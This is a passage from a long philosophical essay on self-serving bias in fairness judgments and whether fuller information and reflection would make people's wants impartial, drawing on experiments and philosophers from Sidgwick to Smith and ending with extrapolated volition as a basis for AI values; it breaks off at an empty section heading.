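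Suppose Carla and Dev each have $100 to divide with a stranger. Carla thinks it fair to keep $50, and her b, which reflects how much she cares about fairness, is 5, so she keeps 50 + 20 = $70. Dev has persuaded himself that it is fair to keep $60, but he cares more about fairness than Carla, with a b of 10, so he keeps 60 + 10 = $70. Carla is in a stable conflict and knows that she is taking $20 too much. Dev has a biased judgment and thinks he is taking only $10 too much. Anyone who sees only the $70 cannot tell them apart, and asking them what is fair will help only if they answer honestly. Eve, who cares only about her money and her reputation, might say that $50 was fair and keep as much as she could without anyone noticing.

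### Spectators and stakeholders

One way to measure m is to ask people to divide money among other people. A spectator gets none of the money herself, so the first term in the model drops out and she has no reason to choose anything but m.

In an experiment that James Konow published in 2000, students earned money by preparing letters for mailing, and someone then divided the joint earnings. Some dividers were stakeholders, who kept one of the shares. Others were spectators, who received a fixed fee and divided the money between two strangers. Spectators tended to reward people for how much they had worked and to ignore differences due to luck. Stakeholders took more for themselves. Part of that difference looks like Carla's conflict, but Konow also found signs of Dev's bias. People who had first divided money in their own favour, and then acted as spectators, leaned towards the view of fairness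 that had suited them earlier, even though they no longer had anything to gain by it.

Cappelen and his colleagues found that people also disagree about what is fair for reasons that have little to do with their own stake. In their 2007 experiment, students invested money at randomly assigned rates of return, then proposed how to divide the total with a partner. Some proposals fitted the view that an equal split is fair, others the view that each person should keep what their investment produced, and others the view that shares should depend on how much each person chose to invest, regardless of their rate of return. Cappelen, Tungodden and others later had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries decide, as spectators, how to divide two strangers' earnings. Views of which inequalities are fair varied widely between countries. Removing people's personal stake therefore removes one source of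 disagreement but leaves other differences of moral opinion.

### How a stake changes the judgment

To separate bias from the wish to win, an experimenter needs people who want the same thing equally but formed their judgments in different circumstances. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in a 1995 experiment based on a lawsuit. Two participants took opposite sides in a motorcyclist's $100,000 suit against a car driver and had to agree on a settlement. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read it. Before bargaining, they privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and wrote down what they thought a fair settlement would be.

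Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others learned afterwards. The motorcyclists' guesses about the award averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers' when participants knew their side first, compared with about $7,000 higher when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side first also made pairs less likely to settle, with 28% failing to reach agreement, compared with 6% of the other pairs.

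Both groups bargained with the same evidence and the same reasons to want a good deal. They differed only in whether they had known their side while reading the evidence. That timing should have made no difference if they had been in a stable conflict like Carla's or had been saying whatever suited them. No one gained by giving a biased guess, since the bonus rewarded accuracy. The most natural explanation is that people who knew their side noticed and remembered the testimony that helped it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this and related experiments and concluded that the bias came from selective evaluation of information. The bias caused deadlocks, which experimenters could reduce by making bargainers less biased.

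Self-serving judgments of fairness also appear in labour disputes. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had negotiators bargain under the threat of a strike costly to both sides. The more their judgments of a fair outcome favoured their own side, the longer the strikes lasted. Extra background information about the dispute increased the bias, perhaps because it gave each side more to select from. The bias was smaller after negotiation than before it. Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving judgments in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

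Groups can be biased in their own favor and still agree on much. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which Chinese and American participants judged how their countries should share the cost of reducing climate change. Both groups thought the United States should pay more than China, but the Americans put the US share only somewhat above half, while the Chinese participants put it much higher.

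Self-serving bias is most likely when there is no clear measure of what is fair. A lottery with two tickets leaves little room for it, which is one reason Ruth and Daniel can agree so easily. If the hospital announced that the drug would go to the child who needed it more, Ruth would probably find Mia's chart more worrying, Daniel would probably find Tom's more worrying, and both would be sincere.

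### Talk, and what people do when it costs something

Bonnefon's respondents did not have to buy a car or risk their lives in one, so their answers might not reflect what they would really do. But people who only wanted to look good could have claimed that they would buy the more moral car, and most respondents readily admitted that they would rather not.

Stated willingness to make sacrifices also varies with how researchers ask. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), a study with a virtual-reality driving simulator, participants could save figures on the road by driving off a cliff. About half were consistently willing to do so to save a single figure. That is far more than the 23% who approved of such a sacrifice in the car survey, although the two tasks are not strictly comparable. The simulator is more vivid than a survey, but participants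 were in no physical danger in either.

People can choose differently when real money is at stake. *What we say and what we do* compared people who had a real choice between money and sparing a stranger electric shocks with people who only imagined that choice. One of the experiments had 46 participants, and the researchers took great care to convince those facing the real choice that the stranger would receive the shocks. People facing the real choice kept more of the money, so the imagined choices would have given too high an estimate of how much people would give up to protect a stranger.

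The psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who adopt a fair procedure and then evade it. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) describes three small studies in which 80 female students assigned two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. One task gave a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. In the first study, which didn't mention morality to the students, 16 of 20 took the better task, although very few of them later thought this was moral. In another version, the students could flip a coin in private, and 10 of 20 did so. Nine of the ten who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't.

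A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about once in a hundred trials, so some of the students must have ignored it or flipped it again. But ten people are too few to show how common this is. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three larger versions online, with 1,151 participants. Participants could take either five or twenty minutes of arithmetic, and the other person would get whichever task was left.

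In the largest study, 53% of 607 people took the short task, 7% took the long one, and 40% said they would flip their own coin. Of the 242 who chose the coin, 69% reported that it had given them the short task. If the coins were fair, about 121 people should have got the long task, but only 74 said they had. So roughly three in five of those who got the long task accepted fifteen extra minutes of arithmetic when nobody could have caught them lying. The proportion was almost the same in the first study, where 101 people chose the coin. This is much less gloomy than Batson's nine out of ten, at least for people who have already chosen to use a coin.

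In the other study, a computer replaced the coin and always assigned the long task. Of 233 people who used it and then chose a task, 88% did the short one anyway. Dong and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted the draw was random. The instructions had also pointed out that participants would have to start the assigned task themselves, which made the chance to cheat hard to miss.

Dong and colleagues also led some participants to feel morally superior, for example by telling them that they had scored higher than most people on a morality test. In the largest study, this raised the share who chose the coin or the long task from 43% to 51%, but it did not make those who flipped the coin more honest about the result. Choosing the coin was partly a way to appear fair without committing to a fair result. The people who lost the flip and reported it are better evidence of a stable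 conflict, because they wanted the short task but believed the procedure was fair and accepted its result.

Some of the cheats may also have deceived themselves. In Batson's experiments, people who flipped the coin and took the better task rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether this was only because some of the flippers had honestly won, and found no support for that explanation. An earlier paper by Batson's group, also called *Moral Hypocrisy*, examined how the self-deception works. Labelling the sides of the coin so that nobody could misread the result did not make the outcome fair, but making people self-aware did, apparently because they then compared their behaviour with their own standards.

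That remedy worked only if people had moral standards in mind before they acted. Otherwise, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. So someone in Carla's position can end up in Dev's if she takes more than she thinks is fair, finds that uncomfortable, and revises her view of what is fair.

### Not knowing which person you are

If a personal stake distorts people's judgments, hiding it from them should help. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested a short exercise based on this idea in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Participants first said what they would want, purely from self-interest, if they were equally likely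 to be any of the people affected in a case. They then judged the ordinary version of that case.

One case involved a self-driving car that could either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill nine pedestrians. Behind the veil of ignorance, a participant has a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, so a selfish person would want the car to swerve. Participants who had done this exercise were later more likely to think it acceptable to program the car to save the nine. In an experiment with 735 people, a comparison group also reasoned about probabilities and imagined both positions, but with a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. They were less likely to favour saving the nine, so the effect depended on giving participants an equal chance of being each person in the story.

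Martin and colleagues object that the exercise makes saving the nine the safer bet for a selfish person, so it cannot reveal concern for others. This fairly describes the choice behind the veil, but the main result is the later judgment, which participants made after the exercise and without instructions to be selfish.

The clearest evidence that the veil of ignorance reduces self-serving bias comes from the early months of COVID-19. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked American participants whether it was acceptable for a hospital to give its last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived just before. Whichever patient received it would live to 80. The table shows the share who said yes in the larger of two studies, with the number of people in brackets.

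| Age of participant | Without the veil exercise | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% (292) | 62% (199) |
| 31–59 | 47% (399) | 61% (256) |
| 60 and over | 33% (73) | 62% (37) |

Without the exercise, older people were half as likely as younger people to approve of a rule that would work against them. After the exercise, age made no detectable difference. The last figure comes from only 37 people, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check. With those people included, the figure was 55% of 74, still a large change.

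Another explanation is that the exercise simply reminded participants that the younger patient stood to gain 55 years and the older one only 15. But a reminder might also have changed the youngest group's answers, which hardly moved. Preferences also differed by age behind the veil. If they had not known which patient they were, 83% of the youngest participants would have wanted the doctor to save the younger one, compared with 62% of the oldest.

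Choosing behind a veil of ignorance can lead people to other rules too. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes five studies in which people chose a principle for an AI system that would help the members of a group. Those who did not know their own position were more likely to prefer helping the worst off over producing the largest total. They were also more likely to stand by their choice later than those who had known their position. Huang's participants, by contrast, moved towards saving the most lives or years of life. The results do not contradict each other, because the participants faced different choices, but not knowing one's position does not lead people to the same rule in every case.

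These experiments measured judgments, support for policies and, in one case, donations to a more effective or a less effective charity. They did not measure what people wanted for themselves once they knew who they were. A woman of 70 might come to think that a younger patient should have the ventilator and still desperately want the ventilator for her husband. The veil of ignorance would have removed her bias but left a lasting conflict between her judgment and what she wants.

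### From the laboratory to idealized people

Each of the three explanations fits some of the evidence. The lawsuit and ventilator experiments show that having a stake changes moral judgments themselves, and Konow's stakeholders seem to have carried that change into decisions where they had no stake. Cheap talk explains why people keep more money when the choice is real, and partly explains the appeal of choosing a coin. The people who lost and did the long task show that conflict can remain when someone is sincere. The car surveys are the hardest to match to an explanation, since neither of the answers they compare had consequences for the respondents, but respondents were frank about what they would buy, which makes a real conflict likely.

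The size of the gap is harder to predict when much more is at stake. In the model, the share a person keeps is m/X + 1/b. If m is a fixed fraction of the total, X, she keeps the same share of a million dollars as of a hundred. That result follows from how the economists defined the penalty, and it isn't a reliable guide when a child's life is at stake. Higher stakes strengthen a person's reasons to favour her own side, but they also make taking more than her share a more serious wrong. Ruth might break a rule for Mia that she would never break to avoid fifteen minutes of arithmetic, or she might take the rule more seriously because another child's life depended on it.

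The participants also had not gone through anything like idealized reflection. They had a few minutes, a short description and their existing habits, and even the veil exercise only asks people to suppose briefly that they might be someone else. The people assigned the motorcyclist's side in Babcock's experiment would probably have disowned their guesses if they had learned how much those guesses depended on when they were told their side, so it is reasonable to expect an idealized person to lose that kind of bias. The people who flipped a coin and still wanted the short task had not made that kind of mistake, and none of these experiments tested whether longer reflection would have changed what they wanted.

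## Would fuller information and reflection make personal wants impartial?

None of these experiments could show what people would want if they knew every relevant fact and had years to think. Several philosophers have argued that someone who fully understood her situation would stop giving special weight to herself and the people close to her. If they are right, Ruth's hope that Mia wins the draw rests on some kind of mistake, and with enough reflection she would hope equally for both children.

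### One person among others

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a purely selfish person fails to see himself as one person among others. He began with a similar point about time. If you will be in Rome in six weeks and will have a reason to speak Italian then, most people would say that you already have a reason to start learning it, even if you don't want to today. Nagel explained this by arguing that the present is only one time among others that are equally real. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, contrasts this with Hume's view that rational action depends on desires, which vary between people and change over time.

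Nagel then applied the same idea to people. He called a reason subjective if it refers to the person who has it, as in "this will stop my toothache". An objective reason has no such reference, as in "this will stop someone's toothache", and it gives everybody a reason to help. His argument against purely subjective reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. When Ruth judges that she has a reason to see a dentist, she does more than describe herself. She accepts a justification for wanting her toothache to stop.
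2. Ruth can also think about herself from the outside, as one of many people, without using the word "I". Whatever she judges about herself from the inside, she must be able to judge about that person from the outside.
3. Her judgment from the outside must therefore also include a justification for wanting that person's toothache to stop.
4. If her reason were purely subjective, the outside judgment would include no such justification, because nothing seen from the outside makes her special.
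5. Someone who recognises only subjective reasons therefore cannot make the same judgment about herself from both points of view.

Nagel concluded that all reasons must be objective. As Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in Kant's tradition, puts it, if it is good for me to have something, we must regard it as good absolutely that I have it. Thomas explains in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* that Nagel accused people who refuse to be moved by morality of implicitly accepting a form of solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists.

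That accusation is hard to believe of an ordinary selfish person, who may know that other people feel pain. The weak point is the third step. An egoist can look at everyone from the outside and judge that each person has a reason to stop their own toothache. In making this judgment, the egoist regards Ruth and Daniel as equally real and does not use the word "I", but the judgment gives Ruth no reason to care about Daniel's teeth. Nagel would say that the judgment has lost its connection to motivation. But a chess player can also judge that her opponent has reason to move a bishop without wanting him to move it.

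*Nagel's Internalism* describes his thesis as the claim that when we cite a reason, we implicitly regard what we are pursuing as having value for anyone in a similar situation. This could mean that anyone with a toothache has a reason to treat their own, or that everyone has a reason to help whoever has a toothache. An egoist can accept the first reading, and only the second would make her impartial.

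Nagel gave up the general conclusion. According to *Practical objectivity, freedom and a realistic autonomy*, a chapter on his work, he was already starting to revise his view of reasons in the book's preface. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he still held that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, but he allowed that a person can have reasons that others don't share. If you badly want to climb Kilimanjaro, you have a reason to climb it, but others need not have a reason to want you to reach the top.

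### Sidgwick's two rational aims

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick had already seen how an egoist could resist an argument like Nagel's. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from everybody's point of view, Sidgwick could reply that an equal amount of anyone else's happiness must be just as good. But a more careful egoist says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, and Sidgwick did not think anyone could prove him wrong. In the third step of his argument, Nagel tries to show that even the careful egoist has to claim that his happiness is good from everybody's point of view.

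Sidgwick found two principles self-evident: that he should aim at his own greatest happiness over his whole life, and that he should treat anyone else's happiness as no less important than his own. These principles would never conflict in practice if a just God rewarded everyone who served the general happiness, but Sidgwick did not think that ethics could establish that such a God exists. He called the unresolved conflict a dualism of practical reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to resolve it by arguing that natural selection would have made egoism seem true to us whether or not it was.

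Fuller information might also give people reason to become impartial if impartial people had better lives. *Why Should I Be Moral?* (Hooker 1986) accepts that you will probably have a richer life if you care strongly about some things besides yourself, even if this sometimes leads you to do what is worse for you. But Hooker thought self-interest supported concern for only a fairly small number of people, along with moral motives that do not always override other motives. A fully informed person who wanted only a good life for herself would therefore have reason to love a few people intensely, but no reason to become impartial. Hooker also concluded, reluctantly, that moral reasons are not always stronger than other reasons.

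Sidgwick's two principles do not fit Ruth well, since she is neither an egoist nor equally concerned for everyone. Broad called her kind of concern self-referential altruism, meaning concern for others that depends on how they are related to oneself. If careful thought could not move Sidgwick's egoist, it is hard to see why it should move Ruth, since her concern is much easier to defend than egoism.

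### Caring less about one's own future

Sidgwick also challenged egoists to explain why, if a person is only a series of connected experiences, one part of the series should care more about a later part than about someone else's series. Derek Parfit took up this question in *Reasons and Persons*, where he defended a reductive view of personal identity. On this view, a person's existence over time consists only in a body, a brain, and a series of related physical and mental events, with no soul or other further fact that makes a future person you.

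Parfit's best-known argument is about a person who divides. Suppose surgeons could transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and both resulting people woke up with your memories, character and plans. You cannot be both of them, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to say that you are one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, you no longer exist. But if only one transplant had succeeded, you would have counted it as survival, and your relation to each of the two people is just as close as in that case. It would be odd to regard a double success as equivalent to death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than identity. Your connection to yourself at eighty is much weaker than your connection to yourself next week.

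If concern should follow connection, Ruth has less reason to favour her distant future self. Suppose she gives 10 times as much weight to herself at eighty as to a stranger, and after reading Parfit reduces this to 4. She cares no more about the stranger than before, but she would now accept a loss at eighty to give the stranger a benefit 5 times as large, which she would have refused before. So the argument can make a person more impartial in practice even if it only reduces her concern for herself. But it doesn't bring the ratio down to 1, and it hardly affects her concern for the person she will be next week.

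Parfit reported a larger change in his own case. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the glass walls disappeared when he changed his view. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of other people. This is one philosopher's report, and he didn't claim that everyone who accepted his view had to react the same way. He thought one could defensibly conclude either that nobody has a reason to be specially concerned about their own future or that psychological connection provides such a reason.

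The argument has even less effect on love for others. Ruth's devotion to Mia never depended on believing that she and Mia were the same person. If Mia, like Ruth, is only a series of connected events, then so is Tom, and Ruth still loves Mia and not Tom.

Bernard Williams rejected the starting point of arguments like these. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he argued that each of us has some projects and attachments that give us a reason to go on living at all. Someone devoted to her children, her music or her country wants to survive largely because of them. Williams thought it unreasonable to expect her to give them up for an impartially better world, because without them she might have no interest in being in that world.

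Williams also discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would justify his saving her by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this. Williams said that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped it would be enough for him to think that she was his wife.

Williams's argument shows that people do not become impartial simply by setting aside everything else they care about. If Ruth set aside all her attachments to reflect, she might not care what happened to anybody. But the argument leaves open that someone could be impartial after reflection, because their deepest project could itself be impartial, such as ending malaria.

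### Would rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith held in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge in their desires, whatever they had wanted before. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, explains that on Smith's account, what you have reason to do depends on what a fully rational agent would want you to do. If different rational agents wanted different things, Smith thought, there would be no such reasons.

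Smith's conditions for full rationality largely follow Williams's. You must have no false beliefs, have every relevant true belief, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding the means to your ends, imagining your options vividly, and working out what an end involves, such as what would make an evening entertaining. Smith added that you must not be suffering from something like depression, and that your desires must form a coherent and justified whole. Someone who wanted to help everyone except people born on a Tuesday would probably drop the exception if he met these conditions, because none of his other desires would support it.

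Lillehammer points out that this process is the same for everybody and includes learning all the relevant facts. Any differences in what people want at the end would therefore have to come from what they wanted at the start. Williams expected such differences to remain, because he thought people always deliberate from the motives they already have. Smith thought reasoning with others could create new basic desires and destroy old ones, so the starting point would no longer matter.

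Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, found no good reason to expect that fuller information and reflection would make personal wants impartial. Smith had argued that people often come to agree after moral argument, and that the best explanation is that they are discovering moral truths. He also noted that disputes that once seemed hopeless had ended, and that people share words such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate. Sobel replied that a community that shares such words already agrees about a great deal, so further agreement among its members is little evidence of the power of reason. He added that much of the moral agreement in history came from factual errors, force, or arguments addressed to people in no position to object.

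Smith based his optimism partly on Parfit's suggestion that ethics without religion is very young and might still make great progress. Sobel pointed out that this suggestion weakens the argument from history. If people reached most of their past agreements with the help of religious authority, those agreements are poor evidence of what people would conclude without it. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel thought he had not supplied any.

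Sobel also denied that reasons require convergence. Smith worried that if rational people could want different things, my reasons would depend on what I happened to want, which seems arbitrary. But if I prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, that is enough to give me a reason to choose chocolate, even though someone else could be perfectly rational and prefer vanilla. On Smith's view, if the desires of rational people did not all converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain, and Sobel found this hard to take seriously.

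### The same want and opposite hopes

Even if Smith had been right, Ruth and Daniel might still have been rivals. In one case he discussed, two strangers are drowning on your left, your own child is drowning on your right, and you can swim only one way. He accepted that "it's my child" can be a genuine reason to swim right. To allow for such reasons, he counted people as converging when their desires have the same *de se* content, as Ruth's and Daniel's do.

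Sobel distinguishes this from agreement about which reasons each person has, and from wanting the same state of the world. The hospital case shows how much the difference matters.

| What might converge | Ruth | Daniel | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reasons | Each parent has a reason to want their own child saved | Each parent has a reason to want their own child saved | Yes |
| Desires about oneself | That my child is saved | That my child is saved | Yes |
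| Outcomes desired | Mia gets the dose | Tom gets the dose | No |

Sobel's simplest example of what Smith means by convergence is a world in which all rational agents want only their own pleasure. These perfect egoists would have converged completely, so convergence in Smith's sense does not guarantee impartial or even peaceful aims.

Matters of taste are another apparent exception. Smith, who prefers beer to wine, treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances and does not expect reflection to give everyone the same preference. He can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would be a good place for him to go. So a beer drinker and a wine drinker could converge on what to choose in each other's circumstances.

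This doesn't work for everything people want. Sobel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. He wanted not to be cruel, however, even if he came to want to be. Gibbard called preferences of the second kind ideals. Some are moral, but others concern what sort of person to be. One person may want to dress well even at times when she doesn't care how she looks, while another considers clothes a matter of taste. For the full convergence Smith had in mind, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and share all the same ideals.

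Ruth's love for Mia is more like an ideal than a taste. If she imagines losing all feeling for Mia after an illness, she still wants Mia to get the drug in that case. Daniel feels the same about Tom. Ruth could also agree that if she were Tom's parent, she should want Tom to have it. They would then converge in Smith's sense on every case, real or imaginary, but each would still hope the other's child lost the draw.

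Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that this creates a problem for Smith's own theory. He imagines two parents who each have a drowning child, with only one life-preserver between them. Smith held that we have reason to do what it is desirable for us to do, and that what is desirable is the same for everyone. The parents' reasons would therefore imply that saving each child is more desirable than saving the other, which is a contradiction. Smith's theory can avoid it only if the two rescues are equally desirable. A bystander may see them that way, but this leaves out the special reason each parent has to save their own child.

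Howard's solution is to assign value to aims described from the agent's own point of view, such as saving one's own child. All rational people could recognise the value of that aim. This would make Smith's theory consistent, but the parents would still be competing for the life-preserver.

### What Smith thinks now

Smith has since abandoned his original argument for convergence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he describes two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers all of the other's arguments and tries to make his own beliefs coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another. Smith could not say which of them had failed to reason ideally without already knowing who was right. Relying on that knowledge would make his argument circular, because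 he had hoped to use the convergence of ideal reasoners to show that there were moral facts.

Smith now defends a more limited convergence, with an argument based on what it is to be an agent. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and then act on those beliefs, and some are better at this than others. An ideal agent would reliably do what she has most reason to do. But her future self might undo what she is working for today, and other people might stop her. Smith thinks the solution is for every ideal agent to want everyone to have the abilities they need to learn and act, and to want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities.

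Ruth would clearly be more successful if other people wanted to help her and not interfere with her, but it is less clear why she would be a worse agent if she did not want the same for them. To explain this, Smith has to assume that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so that each one's success depends on everyone's restraint. An egoist could object that this shows what makes a community of agents successful, not what makes one agent good. Nagel faced a similar objection, since he and Smith both move from what a person needs for herself to what everyone should want for anyone.

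Even if the new argument works, most of what people want would remain personal. Smith says that we have reasons to help and not to interfere, and otherwise to do whatever we want. Ideal agents may lead very different lives, and he thinks he was wrong to insist that such differences had to disappear. He also admits that the argument leaves the weight of each reason very vague, and he expects that people will need social rules to settle it. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) likewise defends two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other. In the hospital, an ideal Ruth would want Tom to live and would not steal the dose. But under Smith's argument, she could still hope that Mia won, as long as she helped and did not interfere.

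### Good advice that people may not take

What Ruth would want after perfect reflection is a separate question from whether real people would reflect and act on the result. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider the second question in Forethought's essay, for a future in which everyone has superintelligent AI advisers. Each person could then run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. Some readers of early drafts thought that, under such conditions, even a dictator would probably discover what was truly good and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. They think it unlikely that most people with power would converge on a correct view of the good and want to promote it.

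One reason they give is that people may stay self-interested. Two selfish people could have AI advisers that agreed completely about what was good for the world. Each person would still listen only to advice on how to get more of what they wanted, and if this is a mistake, it is not one about the facts.

People may also decline to act on the conclusions they would reach by reflecting. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer be able to justify giving your partner's interests special importance, and would want to spend the money differently. Forethought asks whether you would go along with this. Many people would buy the present anyway, and like Williams they might think that needing a justification was already a bad sign. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject the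 idea of such reflection as confused, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealized self as an undesirable alien. They offer no survey to support this, but it would explain why few people seem eager to find out whether they are wrong about morality.

Others might agree to reflect only within limits. A politician usually chooses advisers who share her outlook and asks them how to put it into practice, not whether it is fundamentally mistaken. People could choose their AI advisers the same way and tell them not to question a religion or a commitment to one nation's interests. Even a willing listener might be unable to follow the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

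People might also avoid an argument because they expect it to persuade them. Imagine that Nadia hears of a lecture that persuades everyone who attends to give away most of what they own. She wants to keep her house, so she has a good reason not to go. Avoiding the lecture would be self-deception if she also wanted to do what is best, whatever that turned out to be. If she doesn't want that, staying away is an effective way to get what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this danger is greater if there are objective moral truths, because the true morality would probably seem very strange to us and require things we do not already want.

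If there are no such truths, they see little reason for people to end up with the same moral views. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection works this way, our present agreement about health and prosperity is little evidence of where long reflection would lead. But the comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together, which someone like Smith would have denied in 1994.

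Even if people were willing to reflect without limits and act on the results, their indexical wants could still prevent them from converging. Forethought points out that no society could converge on everyone's present preferences. The same holds for their preferences after reflection, if these still include indexical wants.

### People who already want to do the most good

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, considers the more modest claim that the true morality is whatever people who want to act as morally or altruistically as possible would agree on under ideal conditions of reflection. He thinks even this is almost certainly false in its strongest form, though he expects some convergence.

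The restriction makes the claim more plausible because it excludes the people who would be hardest to convince. The claim doesn't cover a selfish person who finds the truth about morality boring, so he is not a counterexample. Similarly, people who all want to win at chess might come to agree about the best opening, but this would not show that everyone who thought about chess long enough would want to play.

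Gloor's claim also leaves out a large part of what altruistic people want. Ruth might sincerely want to do the most altruistic thing and give generously to charity. If she and other altruists reflected together, they might all agree that a lottery was the best way to assign the dose. But Ruth hopes that Mia wins, and not because she thinks that would be the most altruistic outcome. Nothing in Gloor's claim implies that she would stop hoping for it, because the claim is about what people would conclude is best, not how much they would care about that compared with everything else they love.

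### What more information could change

Reflection could still end many conflicts between people. Suppose Paul hopes that his neighbour's bakery will fail because he thinks she poisoned his dog. If he learned that the dog had died of old age, he would no longer have a reason for his spite. A fully informed person would also see through the kind of self-deception that let some participants in the coin experiments take the better task and feel good about it. If Ruth had persuaded herself that Mia was much sicker than Tom, she would see her mistake if she looked honestly at their charts.

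Information can remove a conflict even if nobody becomes more impartial. Two families might compete for the last place at a school because both think the school down the road is worse. If they learned that it was just as good, one family could happily go there, though each would still care most about its own child.

Spite does not always rest on an error, however. Someone may know that a rival has done nothing wrong and still enjoy the rival's failures. More information would not correct this, but the spite might lose its appeal if the person thought hard about its source or found that it fitted badly with their other wants.

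Ruth's hope for Mia survives reflection much better. She already knows that Tom's life matters as much as Mia's, that Daniel loves Tom as much as she loves Mia, and that she would be praying for Tom if she were his mother. Knowing this doesn't make her indifferent to who wins, and it is hard to think of another fact about the two children that would. She and Daniel want different outcomes because Mia is her daughter and Tom is his son, and neither of them is mistaken about that. Nagel might have said that she is wrong to think it matters so much. But this would be a disagreement about what follows from the facts, and Sidgwick, despite careful thought, could not find a proof that would settle it.

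If Ruth spent a year with Tom, she would probably come to love him, and might then find the draw unbearable whoever won. That would not show that she had been wrong before, just as falling in love does not show that you were wrong to be single. Anyone planning an idealized reflection for Ruth would have to decide how much time she should spend with Tom, and that decision would partly determine what she ended up wanting.

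## Does extrapolated volition aim at morality or at everything people want?

If Ruth still hopes that Mia wins the draw, no matter how long she reflects, her extrapolated volition contains both that hope and her belief that a lottery is fair. Anyone who builds an AI to serve that volition has to decide whether the AI should act on both. Philosophers imagined idealized people long before anyone thought of building an AI around them, but for different purposes.

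### The adviser and the observer

Peter Railton used an idealized person to explain what is good for someone. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and situation and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus cares about Lonnie, and his role doesn't require him to consider whether another traveller needs the fluids more.

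Roderick Firth argued in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is consistent, dispassionate and disinterested. A disinterested observer can want people to be happy, but he has no desire that depends on a fact we could state only with a proper name or a word like "I" or "my". Ruth would have to give up her hope for Mia to be Firth's observer, since she has it only because Mia is *her* daughter.

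Railton used full information to define each person's own good. His theory of moral rightness added a requirement. It asked what people would approve of if they had full information and also counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Firth's observer knows about as much as Lonnie-Plus does, but Firth made the observer disinterested from the start.

Extrapolated volition is closer to Railton's adviser. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. A friend who knew this would not be helping Fred by giving him box A, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. Like Lonnie, Fred is mistaken about how to get what he wants, and the question of whether someone else has a better claim to the diamond does not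 come up.

But extrapolated volition is broader than a person's own good. If Fred wanted the diamond for his sister, his volition would still be for box B. Like Bob's wish for his sister, this is a problem for Railton's theory of a person's good, but not for extrapolated volition, which is a theory of what Fred wants rather than what benefits him. Extrapolated volition applies the idea of an informed adviser to Fred's total preference.

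### Fairness, fun and naughtiness

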